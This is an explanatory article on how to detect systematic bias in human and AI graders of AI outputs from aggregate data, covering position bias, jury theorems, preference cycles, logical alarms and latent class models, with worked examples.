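# Detecting systematic bias in the grading of AI outputs from aggregate data

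## What it means for a group of graders to be biased

Developers measure AI systems by having graders, who may be people or other AI models, judge the systems' outputs. A grader may pass or fail an output, score it, or choose between two answers. Averaging many graders' verdicts tends to cancel out mistakes with no common direction, but not mistakes that lean one way, such as toward longer answers. Statisticians call this lean systematic error, or bias. A list of correct verdicts would make bias easy to detect, but no such list exists for much of what AI systems write. Evaluators then have only aggregate data, such as totals, averages, rates of agreement, and differences between groups of graders.

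Totals alone can show the direction of a bias, even when they can't show which verdict is wrong on any given pair. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three AI models compare pairs of machine-written summaries and showed every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, gave verdicts that shifted with the order on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 of them, and whichever came first both times on one. The other 113 fitted neither pattern. On each of the 794 pairs, the model preferred one summary and then the other, so at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, and the 1,588 verdicts on these pairs include at least 794 errors. An inconsistent but unbiased grader would favour the first position about as often as the second, so a split of 794 to 1 shows a bias towards the second. The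 other two models also favoured the second position, by 273 to 27 for GPT-4o-mini and by 68 to 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

### How people, models and tests grade AI outputs

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, sorts grading methods by whether people, AI models or ordinary code do the grading. Human raters, who may be subject specialists or crowdworkers, are slow and expensive, and developers use their verdicts to calibrate the cheaper methods. Some human grading is done by voting, as on arena sites, where visitors pick the better of two models' answers to the same question and the site ranks the models from the votes.

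An AI model can do the same jobs. The developer gives it written criteria and asks for a score, or shows it two answers and asks which is better. The two formats can give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes cases in which a model's choice between two answers looks decisive even though it gives them nearly the same score when it grades them separately. AI graders are quick and can grade free-form text, but their verdicts vary from run to run.

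Code offers a third route when success can be checked automatically. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a solution passes only if it makes the failing software tests succeed without breaking any others. The results of such tests can still be biased. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that functionally correct solutions fail. The audited problems were unrepresentative because OpenAI chose them for their failures, but even if every other problem were sound, the flaw would affect about 16% of the whole set. Errors of this type always lower grades, because they mark correct solutions as failures.

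Bias in the grades affects whatever people use them for. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that developers train models on human judgements of their outputs, so raters' limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots can enter the training signal. Grades also determine how systems rank against each other. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, test results also inform the company's decisions about whether a model is safe to deploy.

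### Random and systematic error

Suppose an answer deserves a score θ, and let X be the score that a grader drawn from some group gives it. The group's bias on that answer is

bias = E[X] − θ,

the expected grade minus the true value. Each single grade is then the sum of the true value, the bias, and a random part that averages to zero. If the random parts are independent and have standard deviation σ, the average of n grades has a random error of typical size σ/√n. The bias has no n in it.

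In this example, an answer deserves 6 points out of 10, and the graders' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. The graders also have a shared tendency to score half a point too high. The total error in the last column is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two errors.

| Number of grades averaged | Typical random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
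| 25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first hundred grades help a great deal, but the next 9,900 hardly help at all and make the reader more confident in a wrong score. With 100 grades, a conventional 95% interval runs from about 6.1 to 6.9, which already excludes the true score of 6. With 10,000, it narrows tightly around 6.5. The interval measures only the scatter of the grades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists the conditions under which an average of many estimates converges on the truth. One of them is that the estimates are correct in expectation, meaning that their bias is zero. Collecting more estimates cannot show whether that condition holds.

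The formula also needs a population to take the expectation over. An AI grader's verdict can change between runs even when the question, answers and settings stay the same. Averaging many runs of one grader removes this variation but leaves the grader's habits in place, such as a general strictness. Averaging over many different graders also removes strictness if the lenient graders balance the strict ones. A group of graders is biased if its verdicts still lean one way after this averaging.

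### What a majority does to errors

Many verdicts are choices between two options, and for these the natural counterpart of an average is a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem assumes that one option is correct and that each of n voters, with n odd, picks it with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of a correct majority is then the sum of C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. As n grows, this probability rises toward one if p is above one half and falls toward zero if p is below one half.

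| Voters | Majority correct when p = 0.60 | Majority correct when p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |
| 1,001 | above 99.9% | below 0.1% |

Adding two voters to an existing group shows why. They can change the result only if the majority leads by one vote. When it does, they turn a wrong majority into a right one with probability (1−p)p², and a right one into a wrong one with probability p(1−p)². These probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096 at p = 0.60, so the new voters help on balance, but 0.111 and 0.136 at p = 0.45, so they do harm. Each further pair changes the group's accuracy in the same direction.

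Misleading evidence can make people do worse than a coin flip. *Jury Theorems*, a book chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, gives the example of an innocent defendant who happens to look exactly like the murderer on the security footage. Jurors who attend carefully to that evidence will mostly convict. Voters who became aware that they were usually wrong could reverse every judgement, and the chapter records an argument that such incompetence therefore cannot last. However, a grader without an answer key may never become aware of it.

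AI graders sometimes score this low. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead graders, and it chose correctly 46.3% of the time. The 95% interval reaches 51.1%, so the model may have done no worse than chance, but a majority vote among independent graders of that quality would not improve the result. It is also doubtful that graders are independent in practice. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), AI graders tended to disagree with human voters on the same comparisons, and a majority vote of five did not beat the best single grader.

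Political economists have a more hopeful version of the argument, called the miracle of aggregation, in which most voters need no competence. In his lecture notes *Rational Ignorance and the "Miracle of Aggregation"*, the economist Bryan Caplan supposes that 90% of voters know nothing and vote at random, while 10% are perfectly informed. The random votes split evenly, giving each candidate about 45% of the total, so whoever wins most of the informed voters wins the election.

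In the grading version of the example, 1,000 graders choose between a better and a worse answer. The 900 who guess give each answer about 450 votes, and the 100 who know all choose the better one, which wins by roughly 550 to 450. Chance typically moves the guessers' total by only about 15 votes, so the better answer will almost certainly win. But if the guessers share a slight preference, perhaps for a confident tone, that leads 56% of them to choose the worse answer, the better answer gets only 396 of their votes. With the 100 informed votes it loses 496 to 504, because the guessers' lean of six percentage points outweighs the votes of everyone who knows the answer.

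So the miracle depends on the errors having no common direction. *Majorities Against Utility* (Caplan, 2008) reviews the evidence and concludes that voters' errors "compound rather than cancel." One of Caplan's examples does not rely on expert opinion. In a survey cited in Cato Unbound's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security, which is far larger. Pure guessing would not favour the smaller item by almost three to one. Much of his case, however, rests on differences between the views of the public and those of economists, and that evidence is convincing only to the extent that one trusts the economists.

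### Three claims about error

People who complain about unreliable grading often fail to distinguish three claims that each need separate evidence: that some verdicts are wrong, that the errors tend to be in the same direction, and that specific verdicts are wrong.

MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate graders in the study by Yang and colleagues, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and each change means that at least one of the two verdicts was wrong. This percentage does not show whether the grader favors one position, because a grader that guessed at random on close calls would also change some verdicts. Distinguishing bias from random guessing requires splitting the changes by direction, as Zhang and colleagues did.

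The number of errors a group of graders makes does not determine whether or how it is biased. If 500 of 1,000 outputs deserve to pass, a group that fails 50 good outputs and passes 50 bad ones reports 500 passes, which is the correct total. A second group that fails no good outputs and passes 100 bad ones reports 600. Both groups made 100 errors, but only the second has a biased pass rate. The first group could still be biased toward long outputs, if the bad outputs it passed were all long and the good ones it failed were all short, but the total would not show this. Bias always concerns a particular quantity. For example, in Claude Haiku 4.5's 794 contradictory pairs, every summary won once and lost once, so the tally by summary is even, but the tally by position is 1,588 to 0.

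Knowing the direction of a group's bias does not identify which grades are wrong. If we knew from outside evidence that exactly 500 outputs deserved to pass, at least 100 of the second group's 600 passes would be mistakes. Someone who saw only the totals, and knew that the group failed no good outputs, would give each pass a one in six chance of being undeserved.

Identifying which grades are unsound requires inspecting the individual items. OpenAI did this for SWE-Bench Pro, a later set of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. Even after this work,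 it was still partly unclear whether the errors raised or lowered scores overall, because some tests were too strict and failed correct work, while others checked too little and passed incomplete work. The engineers judged inadequate checking to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

All of this assumes that there is a right answer. AISI openly assumes that each output has a true quality that somebody could in theory know, even if no rater can see it at the time. This is hardly controversial when the question is whether code runs or a sum is correct. But judgements of taste may express desires, with no fact to make them correct, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The wording of a question can determine whether it asks for a preference or a judgement of fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann observe that asking British voters whether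 they prefer to stay in the European Union invites a preference, whereas asking whether membership is better for the country seems to ask about a fact. A rater who says which of two poems she prefers has made no error, unless the developer treats her answer as a verdict on which poem is better.

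## What disagreement proves when there is no answer key

If an item has one right answer, at least one of two different verdicts on it must be wrong. This is true whether the verdicts come from two graders or from the same one, as happened with Claude Haiku 4.5. Across a set of items, these disagreements establish a minimum amount of error, and comparing the graders' totals can prove that some of the error leans in one direction.

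### The least error that disagreement allows

Suppose two graders judge the same items and disagree on a share d of them. Each disagreement contains at least one wrong verdict, so their error rates satisfy

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d,

and at least one grader is wrong on d/2 of the items or more. If only two verdicts are possible, exactly one grader is wrong in each disagreement, and the sum equals d plus twice the share of items on which both are wrong. The shared errors look like any other agreement, which is why d gives only a minimum.

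Two graders can make far more errors than their disagreements prove. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, lists verdicts on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders choose the better of two chatbots' answers or call a tie. OpenAI's GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators disagreed on 11 of the 25, so they made at least 11 errors between them. The list also gives the majority verdict of a group of human experts on each comparison. If those verdicts are right, the panel made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 13, a total of 24.

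With more graders, the minimum error rate depends on the share of graders, m, who gave the most common verdict on each item. All the graders who are right about an item gave the same verdict, so at most a share m can be right. At least 1 − m are therefore wrong on that item, and the average error rate is at least the average of 1 − m over all items. For example, if five graders judge four items and split 5–0, 4–1, 3–2 and 3–2, at least 0 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 of their 20 verdicts are wrong, so their average error rate is at least 25%. The count is exactly five only if the majority is right every time. If the four graders who agreed on the second item were wrong and the fifth was right, the count would be eight.

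Published agreement rates also imply a minimum error rate, though a weaker one. Corrada-Emmanuel cites an agreement rate of about 80% among MT-Bench's human experts. Two experts therefore disagree about 20% of the time, so their average error rate is at least 10%, provided that each comparison has a right answer. The paper proposes that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should always report what the disagreement implies about the experts' accuracy. Full vote counts are better for this than the agreement rate. If a large pool split 80 to 20 on every item, two graders drawn at random would disagree 32% of the time, which implies an average error rate of at least 16%. The vote counts imply at least 20%.

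These results prove error and nothing about its direction.

### When pass rates prove a lean

Let x be the share of items that only grader A passes, and y the share that only grader B passes. The graders disagree on x + y of the items, but their pass rates differ by x − y. Disagreements in opposite directions add to the disagreement rate but cancel in the pass-rate difference, so only the difference is informative about bias.

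Suppose grader A passes 70% of a set and grader B passes 50% of the same set. If a share T of the items deserves to pass, A's bias is 70% − T and B's is 50% − T. Nobody knows T, but it cancels when we subtract one bias from the other, so the two biases differ by 20 percentage points.

| Share that deserves to pass | A's bias | B's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +20 points | 0 |
| 55% | +15 points | −5 points |
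| 60% | +10 points | −10 points |
| 70% | 0 | −20 points |

Whatever T is, either A is too lenient by at least 10 points or B is too strict by at least 10. Determining which is true requires evidence beyond the two pass rates. With several graders, the largest bias is at least half the gap between the highest and lowest pass rates.

The argument requires that both graders judged the same items by the same standard. If a developer told A to pass anything usable and B to pass only excellent work, the gap may reflect those instructions. The argument also covers only the errors on this set, and a small gap could be luck. To judge whether the gap would persist on new items, an evaluator can look at how the disagreements split. Suppose that, out of 100 items, A alone passed 25 and B alone passed 5. If the graders were equally lenient, their 30 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split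 at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

The same subtraction works for any verdict that can be counted. In the list of 25 comparisons, the MT-Bench panel called ten ties and GPT-4 called two, so at least one of them was off by four or more. If the experts' count of seven is right, the panel called three too many and GPT-4 called five too few. On eight comparisons only one of the two graders called a tie, and it was the panel each time.

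### Preference cycles

A single grader can also contradict itself across several comparisons. If it prefers answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking of the three fits all its verdicts, so if a true ranking exists, at least one verdict is wrong. Coin flips would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible sets of outcomes are cyclic.

Counting cycles does not require inspecting every triple. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula that goes back to the statisticians Kendall and Smith. If a grader compares every pair among n answers, and answer i wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cyclic triples is

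T = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2).

In any triple without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and C(sᵢ,2) is the number of triples in which answer i does so. Subtracting the sum of these counts from the total number of triples gives T, the number of cycles. Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ, where Tₘₐₓ is the largest number of cycles possible with n answers, so a grader with no cycles scores 1.

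However, the number of cycles is a poor count of errors. Suppose five answers have the true order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a grader gets every comparison right except that it prefers the worst answer to the best. The answers then win 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, and the formula gives 10 − 7 = 3 cycles, all caused by one wrong verdict. A better measure is the smallest number of verdicts that must be reversed to remove every cycle, which here is one. Reversing every wrong verdict would give the true ranking, whatever it is, and so remove every cycle. The smallest number of reversals is therefore a lower bound on the number of errors.

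When there is one verdict per pair, this best-fitting order is called Slater's ranking. Kemeny's ranking applies the same idea to the individual votes of a group. Suppose nine graders each rank three answers. Three choose the order A, B, C, three choose B, C, A, and three choose C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by six votes to three. Slater's method shows that at least one of these majority verdicts is wrong. Under Kemeny's method, the order A, B, C contradicts three votes on A and B, three on B and C, and six on A and C. That is 12 of the 27 votes, and no other order contradicts fewer, so at least 12 votes are wrong if a true ranking exists. Counting only the minority votes on each pair would prove just nine errors, because that count doesn't require the correct verdicts to form a ranking.

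Finding the fewest reversals is computationally hard when there are many answers. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) proves that this is true even when the majority verdicts come from just three rankings. Fast approximate methods find a set of reversals that removes every cycle, but it may not be the smallest, so their counts may overstate the number of errors proved.

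### How often AI graders produce cycles

Recent studies find cycles in most AI graders, at rates well below random guessing. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers to the same instruction. It produced cycles on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Position bias caused some of the cycles. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions and both orders of presentation, no cycles remained among the 20 models they ranked.

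In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, the rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found at least one cycle in 5.0% of sets of four answers for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Guessing without ties would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets.

A low average rate of inconsistency can hide documents on which a judge is often inconsistent. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) asked four AI models to compare summaries by eight systems for each of 30 documents. On coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cyclic (the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A), but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. In the worst case, Mistral-Small-3.1 produced cycles in 30.4% of one document's triples.

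These cycles prove only a few errors. Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts on coherence contained a cycle on ten of the 30 documents, so at least ten of its 840 verdicts, or 1.2%, were wrong. Yet its overall ranking of the eight systems disagreed with the human ranking on 6 of the 28 pairs. Mistral-Small's ranking disagreed on 13 of the 28, barely better than a random order, although only 4.1% of its triples were cyclic. The human ranking may also contain errors, but differences this large suggest that most disagreement with people produces no cycles.

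A consistent bias would have this effect, because a grader that always prefers the longer answer ranks everything by length and never contradicts itself. Liu and colleagues argue for this reason that cycles expose random error rather than systematic error, and Pokharel and colleagues warn that their own measures cannot detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias. Gupta and Kumar tested whether reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove the cycles would bring the AI rankings closer to the human one. Compared with simple win rates, it helped for one grader, hurt for another and changed nothing for two. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise rather than directional bias. That may be true, but the test cannot rule out a bias in the consistent verdicts.

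Cycle rates can rise with accuracy. Liu and colleagues tried several wordings of the grading instructions. The most accurate wording (85.7%) produced cycles in 6.7% of sets, while the least accurate (76.8%) produced them in only 2.3%. Cautious wording led to more ties, and a tie breaks a cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise found that step-by-step reasoning made pairwise grading both more accurate and more cyclic. A developer who picks the grader with the fewest cycles could therefore get a less accurate one.

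### Cycles without mistakes

The nine graders in the example above may have made no mistakes. Each has a consistent ranking, and consistent rankings can still produce a majority cycle, a paradox Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If three graders rank by accuracy, three by brevity and three by tone, and the developer never said which quality matters, the cycle reflects a difference in values. A majority cycle implies error only if there is one true ranking.

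*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows the paradox without graders, by treating measurements of AI models, such as the share of correct answers, running time and output length, as votes on which model is better. Majority cycles were widespread when measures of accuracy and efficiency were combined in the vote. Such disagreement need not come from measurement error, because one model can be both slower and more accurate than another.

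Different values cannot explain every cycle, though. A consistent grader can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if every grader is consistent, the three majorities add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed two thirds. If 80% of a group prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, the shares add up to 240%, so at least 40% of the graders must have contradicted themselves. Evaluators who see only the totals can therefore sometimes distinguish self-contradiction from differences in values.

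A model can contradict itself without giving a wrong answer. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked LLMs to choose between numbers, between names and between fictional cities, where no option is correct. They combined the votes from 50 wordings of the question, then used an approximate method to remove cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This reversed 17% of the comparisons for numbers, 9% for cities and 7% for names. The share varied far more between single wordings. It was 0.2% when the question was which of two numbers the model "would put first", and a third when it was which number the model would "personally fancy".

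### The no-knowledge alarm

Disagreement can also show that a group of graders fails a required standard. Corrada-Emmanuel calls a test for this a "no-knowledge alarm", because it uses neither the answer key nor the content of the items. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), developed the version for yes/no verdicts. Unlike statistical estimates of accuracy, the alarm does not assume that graders err independently.

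The evaluator counts how often each grader used each label and sets an accuracy that every grader must exceed on each label separately. If the requirement covered only overall accuracy, a grader that says yes to everything would look excellent on a set where most answers are yes. The evaluator then goes through every possible composition of the answer key (for ten yes/no items, the 11 possibilities from zero to ten yeses) and works out the best accuracy each grader could have had, given its counts. If at least one composition allows every grader to meet the requirement, the alarm does not go off. If none does, the alarm goes off because at least one grader has failed, although it cannot show which.

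Suppose one grader says yes to nine of ten items and another says yes to one, and each must be right on more than half of the true yeses and more than half of the true noes. The second grader can be right about at most one true yes, so if the key contained two or more, that grader would get at most half of them right. The key must therefore contain at most one yes and at least nine noes. But the first grader said no only once, so it is right on at most one of those noes. No key meets the requirement for both graders, so the alarm fires.

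The same reasoning gives a shortcut for any number of labels. If a grader used a label r times, it can be right on more than half of the items that deserve that label only if fewer than 2r items deserve it. The grader that used a label least sets the limit for that label. The alarm fires if the limits for all the labels together allow too few items to fill the answer key.

For two graders, ten yes/no items and a requirement of 50%, the shortcut implies that the alarm fires exactly when the graders' numbers of yes verdicts differ by five or more. The alarm is coarse, since the pass-rate argument detects much smaller gaps, and a gap of five already implies that one grader is biased by at least 25 points. In the examples in NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers*, the documentation of Corrada-Emmanuel's software, two yeses against eight set off the alarm and two against three do not,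 which is consistent with this threshold.

### Checking the published example

Corrada-Emmanuel's main demonstration uses the 25 MT-Bench comparisons, where "a" means the first answer is better and "b" means the second is. The paper reports that the panel gave 5 "a" verdicts, 10 "b" and 10 ties, while GPT-4 gave 4, 18 and 3. The 25 correct verdicts could be divided among the three labels in 351 ways. The paper says that none of these would allow both graders to exceed 46% accuracy on every label, so any higher requirement would trigger the alarm.

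That is incorrect. A key with 7 "a", 13 "b" and 5 ties lets both graders exceed 50% everywhere:

| Label | Items in the key | Panel's best possible result | GPT-4's best possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a" | 7 | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| "b" | 13 | 10 of 13 (77%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| tie | 5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

Each grader's remaining five verdicts are errors, and they are consistent with the totals. The panel's five extra ties fall on two items whose correct label is "a" and three whose correct label is "b", while GPT-4's five extra "b" verdicts fall on three "a" items and two ties. Another 24 keys containing all three labels also pass. The highest requirement both graders could meet is two thirds, on a key with 6 "a", 15 "b" and 4 ties, so the alarm should fire only for requirements above two thirds.

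The paper's item-by-item list differs slightly from its totals, with 5 "a", 18 "b" and 2 ties for GPT-4. The example still fails with these counts, because the limit is still two thirds. It also fails when we consider which verdicts fell on which items. One possible answer key has 6 "a", 16 "b" and 3 ties. Under that key, the panel is right on 5 of the "a" items, 10 of the "b" items and all 3 ties, while GPT-4 is right on 4, 15 and 2, so both are again above 50% on every label.

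The mistake is in the example, not the logic. In one case from NTQR's documentation, two graders sort ten items into three labels. One grader's totals are 5, 3 and 2, and the other's are 2, 3 and 5. The software finds that 3 of the 66 possible keys pass, and the shortcut gives the same three. A later page, NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, describes plans to recast the alarm as a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve in under a second. It also warns that the software is for research and education only.

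The example shows that a silent alarm proves little. Judged by the experts' verdicts, GPT-4 recognised at most one of the seven ties, and both graders were right on only one of the four items that deserved "a". Both fell well short of a 50% requirement, but the alarm stayed silent because their totals were compatible with meeting it.

The alarm is weak partly because it uses only totals. Suppose two graders each say yes to five of ten items but never to the same one. Their totals are identical, so the alarm does not go off. Yet they disagree on every item, so exactly one of them is right each time, and at most one of them can be right on more than half of the true yeses. Corrada-Emmanuel derives equations that would take such pairs of verdicts into account, but the published alarm does not use them.

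No refinement of this kind can help when graders agree. If every grader gives the same verdict on every item, they are all perfect under an answer key that matches those verdicts, and that key cannot be ruled out by logic alone. Their pass rates are equal, and a shared preference for longer answers or a confident tone creates no cycles. The MT-Bench panel and GPT-4 agreed on 14 of the 25 comparisons, and the human experts rejected their shared verdict on five of those.

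## Estimating graders' accuracy from their votes alone

Statisticians can infer more than logic alone allows by adding an assumption about how graders make mistakes. A latent class model treats the right answer to each item as an unobserved (latent) variable and estimates the error rates that best explain the pattern of votes. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the right answer to an item is given, one grader's mistake doesn't help predict another's. Under this assumption, graders agree more often than chance only because their votes all track the right answer, so their agreement is evidence of accuracy.

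The method was developed in medicine, where doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no definitive one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated individual observers' error rates without knowing the patients' true condition. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, report that Dawid and Skene's data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

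### Three graders and no answer key

Suppose three graders pass or fail the same items. Let +1 stand for a pass and −1 for a fail, both in the graders' verdicts and in the right answers. Let pᵢ be the probability that grader i is right, and assume it is the same for good and bad items. The product of grader i's verdict and the right answer is +1 if the grader is right and −1 if not, so its average is pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ − 1.

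When we multiply two graders' verdicts, vᵢ and vⱼ, the right answer cancels, because its square is always 1. If the errors are conditionally independent, then

mean of vᵢvⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1).

The left side is the graders' agreement rate minus their disagreement rate, which anyone can compute without an answer key. Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 65%. The mean products are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives

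(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

So 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8, and dividing 0.48 and 0.40 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.5 for the other two graders. The three graders' accuracies are therefore 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75.

However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it leads to accuracies of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. Three graders who are usually wrong in this way would agree with each other exactly as often as the three who are usually right. The analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the votes alone, and so has to assume that the graders are right more than half the time.

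Real graders often err more on one label than on the other. The full model therefore gives each grader a false-pass rate α, the share of bad items it passes, and a false-fail rate β, the share of good items it fails. If a share T of the items deserves to pass, the bias in the grader's pass rate is

bias = (1 − T)α − Tβ.

The model thus appears to give the direction and size of each grader's bias, which the pass-rate argument could not. With n graders, the model has 2n + 1 unknowns, and the shares of items that show each possible voting pattern provide 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers. Two graders give three numbers for five unknowns, three give seven for seven, and four give fifteen for nine, so at least three graders are needed without further assumptions.

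Two graders' votes can be enough to estimate their accuracy if they judge two sets of items that differ in quality. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, compared two tuberculosis tests, the Mantoux and the tine, on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. Each group supplies three numbers, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both groups, there are also six unknowns, made up of four error rates and two disease rates. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients with disease confirmed by bacterial culture, the Mantoux missed 3.0% and the tine 3.3%.

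The match is good, but it checks only the missed cases. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independence for tests that work differently, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the Mantoux and the tine are both skin tests. Someone evaluating AI systems could use the outputs of a strong and a weak system as the two sets. The method would then fail if a grader was more lenient towards one system's style.

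### How the fitting algorithm works

Dawid and Skene used the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating the error rates. Data from Walter and Irwig can illustrate the steps. Three radiologists examined chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for pleural thickening, scarring of the lung lining.

The analyst starts by treating the majority verdict as correct. At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men, or 4.5%, and reader 1 missed 11 of those, which gives that reader a starting miss rate of 14.5%. The next step uses Bayes' rule to compute, for each voting pattern, the chance that a man with that pattern has thickening. For men whom only readers 1 and 2 reported, with T as the share of men who have thickening, the chance is

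T(1−β₁)(1−β₂)β₃ / [T(1−β₁)(1−β₂)β₃ + (1−T)α₁α₂(1−α₃)].

The analyst then counts each man as a fraction of a case. A man with a 95% chance of thickening adds 0.95 to the count of cases and 0.05 to the count of healthy men. The analyst uses these counts to re-estimate T and the error rates, uses those to recalculate each man's chance of thickening, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

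Walter and Irwig's final estimates put thickening at 5.4% of the men. The readers' miss rates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%, and their false-positive rates 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.0%. These imply the following chances:

| Readers who reported thickening | Men | Estimated chance of thickening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,513 | 0.1% |
| 1 only | 23 | 27% |
| 2 only | 59 | 6% |
| 3 only | 21 | 27% |
| 1 and 2 | 12 | 95% |
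| 2 and 3 | 11 | 95% |
| 1 and 3 | 19 | 99% |
| All | 34 | over 99.9% |

Reader 2 reported thickening in 6.9% of the men, about 1.5 percentage points too many by these estimates, while the other two readers reported slightly too few, so reader 2 looks like the least accurate of the three. But Walter and Irwig point out that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes, in which case reader 2 may only look worse for disagreeing with them. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because seven unknowns can match seven numbers exactly, which leaves no data to test the fit.

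### Why votes cannot reveal a shared mistake

The graders with estimated accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 could all be responding to how good an answer looks. In this example, half of the items deserve to pass, but on a random 20% of items, a good answer looks bad or a bad answer looks good. The graders' votes match the answer's appearance with probabilities 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75, and they depart from it independently of one another.

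Every agreement rate stays the same, because the graders' verdicts relate to appearance exactly as they previously related to the truth. The share of items with each voting pattern also stays the same. But a grader who matches the appearance is now right on only 80% of items, and one who departs from it is right on the other 20%, so

true accuracy = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p).

| Grader | Accuracy estimated from votes | True accuracy with the shared error |
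|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Adding more items, or more graders who judge by the same appearance, would not help estimate the graders' accuracy. It would only measure appearance more precisely, and the votes are compatible with any relationship between appearance and the truth.

The shared error can also be entirely in one direction. Suppose 40% of answers are good, but 60% look good because a third of the bad ones have a convincing tone. Grader 1 passes 58% of the items. A latent class model would estimate that 60% deserve to pass, which would make grader 1 seem two points too strict when the grader is actually 18 points too lenient.

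### Estimates checked against the truth

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) examines cases in which researchers fitted a latent class model and also knew the right answers. In one, a survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three wordings, whether they had ever received a bad grade. The registrar's records showed that 26.2%, 59.0% and 25.0% of those with a D or an F denied it under the three wordings. The model, fitted only to the survey answers, estimated these rates at 2.1%, 45.1% and 1.2%. Graduates who hide or have forgotten a bad grade can deny it under every wording, and the model then counts their consistent answers as correct.

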